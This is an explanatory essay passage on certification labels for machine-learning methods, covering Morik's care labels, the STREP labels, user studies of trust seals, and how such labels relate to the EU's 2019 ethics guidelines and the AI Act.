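The Lamarr Institute treats trustworthy AI as a subject for psychologists, philosophers, economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists. Its researchers study everything from collecting data to the effects of the finished application. Their ultimate goal is a certification process that takes a description of a learning method and runs the tests that suit it. They also work on privacy, bias, fairness, explanations adapted to different users, and compliance with regulation.

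The certification goal closely resembles that of the software Morik and colleagues proposed in 2022 for producing care labels. Lamarr's researchers also want to measure resource consumption and test whether programs comply with machine-learning theory. As founding director, Morik probably contributed to this, but the institute's outline of the programme doesn't mention her and lists another director, Jakob Rehof, as the contact.

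The connection is much better documented for the labels. Public money for the Lamarr Institute helped pay for the 2022 paper. Raphael Fischer, one of its nine authors, later developed labels for trained models, and in 2024 he, Thomas Liebig and Morik published a framework for them with software called STREP. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) traces these labels to both the care labels and the EU energy label. The work has continued without Morik as a co-author, for example in Fischer's 2025 poster *Consumer Labels for Boosting AI Trustworthiness*.

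Her influence has limits even here. A STREP label shows measurements of one trained model, including its accuracy, and grades them relative to other models, but it doesn't show whether the program stays within a proven bound. In this respect it is closer to the 2021 labels for neural networks than to the ones for Markov random fields.

Fraunhofer IAIS is another source of Lamarr's agenda. Its 2019 paper on certifying AI, which Morik and colleagues cite, appeared two years before the first care labels. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Poretschkin explains that the team he leads there starts from the application. A program that predicts when machines need maintenance is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, so fairness matters little, but a program that assesses borrowers needs a thorough fairness test. An examiner can check how a company develops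 and runs its systems, or check the product itself, and IAIS has published a catalogue to guide such assessments.

Poretschkin also points out that the test result behind any certificate may no longer hold if the system keeps learning after the test or starts to receive data unlike the data it learned from. STREP labels carry a date of issue, so readers can at least see how old the measurements are.

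Other work at Lamarr resembles Morik's, but there is no sign that it came from her. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a talk in Dortmund, Kamp linked performance guarantees with robustness, patient privacy and explanations that make sense to experts. He and Morik had co-written a paper in 2020, but this is weak evidence that he got the idea from her, because the paper was about learning with limited resources and many researchers want performance guarantees.

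### Do labels help people understand AI?

For the 2025 study, Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people and showed them STREP labels for two models that classify photographs:

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Correct on first guess | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness to corrupted pictures | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per classification | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |

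The model with the A is wrong about twice as often as the model with the C. It gets the better grade because it is faster and uses far less energy. STREP lets users change how much each measurement counts, but someone who sees only the finished label and relies on the letter could easily pick the wrong model for their purpose.

The participants generally liked the labels. They made more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions, and one was reminded of shopping for a washing machine, the comparison Morik had in mind. But some had trouble understanding them. One thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinates, or makes things up, which is a problem with chatbots, not image classifiers. Another didn't know what a green symbol meant. A third, who had trained and deployed many models, asked how the measurements were weighted in the overall grade.

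Hardly anyone mentioned resource use when describing what they needed from AI, but once they saw a label, they began to weigh energy use against accuracy. Morik would presumably welcome this. Labels also give a lot of influence to whoever decides what goes on them, and Fischer and colleagues warn that companies could use adjustable labels to hide trade-offs and make a model look greener than it is.

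The study reveals little about the customers for whom Morik proposed care labels. Fischer and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists and social media, which probably attracted people who already liked the idea. Eleven of the 16 participants rated themselves as engineers or experts and only one as a beginner. Nobody chose the application form's option for people with no understanding of AI. Five participants were former colleagues of at least one of the researchers.

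*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler kind of certificate on a larger and more varied group. The researchers recruited 453 people online and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read about AI systems with a seal of trust, which certified the training data, the system's transparency or a formal verification of its behaviour. The fourth saw no seals. Participants then rated an invented skin-cancer app or self-driving system on a scale from 1 to 5. Co-author Newen's dissertation, *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2025), reproduces the experiment in full.

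The seals made no significant difference to trust, which averaged 3.48 without a seal, 3.53 with the training-data seal, 3.50 with the transparency seal and 3.41 with the verification seal. The researchers suggest that trust was already too high for a seal to raise it, since the averages were well above a midpoint of 2.5. But the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, so trust had plenty of room to rise. A simpler explanation is that the seals were unconvincing, since they came from no known institution and the picture carried a note saying it was a placeholder. About a third of the participants also couldn't recall afterwards which seal, if any, they had seen.

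People who trusted the certifier more also trusted the AI system more. This correlation may not mean much, because participants knew almost nothing about the certifier, and some may simply have rated everything highly. Still, the interviews also suggest that trust in the certifier matters. Nearly half of the interviewees worried that a certifier might be biased or corrupt, and they couldn't agree on who should do the job.

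After seeing all three seals, participants in the experiment most often ranked formal verification first, although they were least familiar with it. This is encouraging for Morik, as they seem to want somebody to prove that a system does what it should, even if they don't know how that works.

The Swiss study *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) found that trust in AI and willingness to use it rose after people saw a certification label, especially where the stakes were high. The researchers surveyed 302 people about uses such as music recommendations and medical diagnosis. They used an existing label for digital services, which requires independent auditors to confirm that a company meets all 35 criteria. A real label backed by an audit may well be more persuasive than a placeholder. But the researchers questioned the same people before and after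 showing them the label, so some may have guessed which answer was expected.

None of these studies tested whether a label helped people understand an AI system. Wischnewski and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the seal, not the system, and the interviews recorded opinions and misreadings. The studies also didn't compare good systems with bad ones. A useful label should raise trust in a system that works and lower it in one that doesn't, so higher trust alone doesn't prove that a label is useful.

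### The seven requirements of 2019

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Most of them concern a whole system and the people around it. Suppose that a bank uses a Markov random field with the junction tree algorithm to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan. The bank would learn the following from the 2022 label:

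| Requirement | What the junction tree label contributes |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | The method reports probabilities, so staff can see which cases are uncertain. Nothing on who may overrule the system. |
| Technical robustness and safety | The calculation is exact and the program passed its tests. Nothing on attacks or on errors in practice. |
| Privacy and data governance | Nothing. |
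| Transparency | The method's main strengths and weaknesses. No explanation of a decision. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No test of how the system treats different groups. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy used on one test problem and one machine. Nothing on social effects. |
| Accountability | Test results that an auditor could repeat. Nothing on who is liable or where to complain. |

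The gap on fairness is the most worrying because the label could mislead people about it. Morik and colleagues count knowledge about a model's fairness or bias as part of what makes a method reliable, but the junction tree algorithm gets its A for reliability because its results are exact. If the bank's past decisions discriminated against some group and the model learned from them, an exact calculation will reproduce that discrimination.

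Some of these gaps would be hard to close with any label for a method. For example, a bank can change who reviews refused loans without changing the method, the model or the code.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act makes several of these expectations binding for "high-risk" systems. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules for these systems won't apply to the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, mentions employment, education and access to essential services among these uses, which also include credit scoring. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

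The first of these dates was originally August 2026. The European Union postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026), the change came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

Article 13 is the part of the Act closest to Morik's care label. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to give instructions to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness and known risks, as well as the computing resources it needs and any necessary "maintenance and care measures". Morik's label covers the resources well and the rest only in part. She also meant it for people who would never open a manual, whereas a deployer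 such as a bank can have its specialists study one.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, which includes understanding its limits, noticing when something goes wrong and overriding or stopping it. A label can help people understand the limits a little. If the bank knows that its method reports probabilities, it can send borderline applications to an employee. But oversight also depends on whether that employee has the time and authority to disagree with the system.

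Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to its purpose. The 2022 label leaves out accuracy, in keeping with the "no free lunch" theorem that no method does well on all problems. A provider therefore can't use the label to show that a system is accurate enough. A STREP label would be more useful for this, provided someone had measured accuracy on data similar to the provider's.

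Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets providers do this assessment themselves for most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. Some biometric systems and many regulated products must be assessed by an independent body. In the interviews about labels, some participants wanted a central, independent authority to certify AI, which the Act does not require for credit scoring.

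Bound checks could become part of these assessments through technical standards. The European Commission calls the standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", because they help companies know what to do and authorities know what to check. A standard could require providers of probabilistic models to show that their programs recover known probabilities. There is no record that the care labels have influenced the standards or the Act.

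On energy, Morik wants considerably more than the Act requires. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk". Providers must give the figures to the authorities on request, so the agencies that Morik and colleagues had in mind in 2022 can now get some of the information they need. For high-risk systems, providers must describe the computing resources used in development in the technical documentation, but they don't have to calculate how much energy those resources used. Neither rule gives customers a way to compare the energy use of two models, as they can with refrigerators.

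### One method, many uses

The biggest mismatch between the Act and the 2022 label is that the label doesn't depend on what people use a method for. Morik and colleagues mention that Markov random fields can fill gaps in satellite images and support medical diagnosis. The same program running on the same machine would get the same label for both uses. Under the Act, filling in the cloud-covered parts of a satellite image would normally be low-risk, while diagnosis could bring the full set of high-risk obligations.

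The 2026 amendment makes a system's purpose matter even more. Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are a "safety component", and the amendment ties this term to the purpose the provider intends. Systems that only assist users or add convenience do not qualify. A navigation app could therefore use a junction tree program to warn drivers of traffic jams without becoming high-risk on this ground. If a city used the same program in traffic signals to prevent collisions, the program could well be a safety component.

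The EU energy label, from which Morik and colleagues took their coloured scale, largely avoids this problem. Refrigerators all do much the same job, so a laboratory can test them under one set of conditions and get results that are roughly right for most kitchens. EU law also sets the limits for each grade separately for each type of product, so a new, better refrigerator doesn't lower the grade of an older one, as can happen with labels that rank models against one another. The EU still has to revise the scale as appliances improve. In 2021 it began to replace the old scale, which went up to A+++, with a stricter one from A to G because so many appliances had reached the top grades.

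Suppliers issue the energy label themselves, but national authorities can check it and punish false claims. Care labels have no legal limits for their grades and no authority to enforce them. Morik and colleagues recognised that research needs support from regulation. They note that work on privacy-preserving data analysis and Europe's data-protection law together advanced citizens' rights, and that nothing similar existed for machine-learning models.

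A label for a method could still save work under the Act. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a city all use the same junction tree program. Somebody could check once that it calculates probabilities correctly, and all three could include the result in their documentation. The bank would then have to show that its own model is accurate and fair for its loan applicants, and the hospital would have to do the same for its patients.
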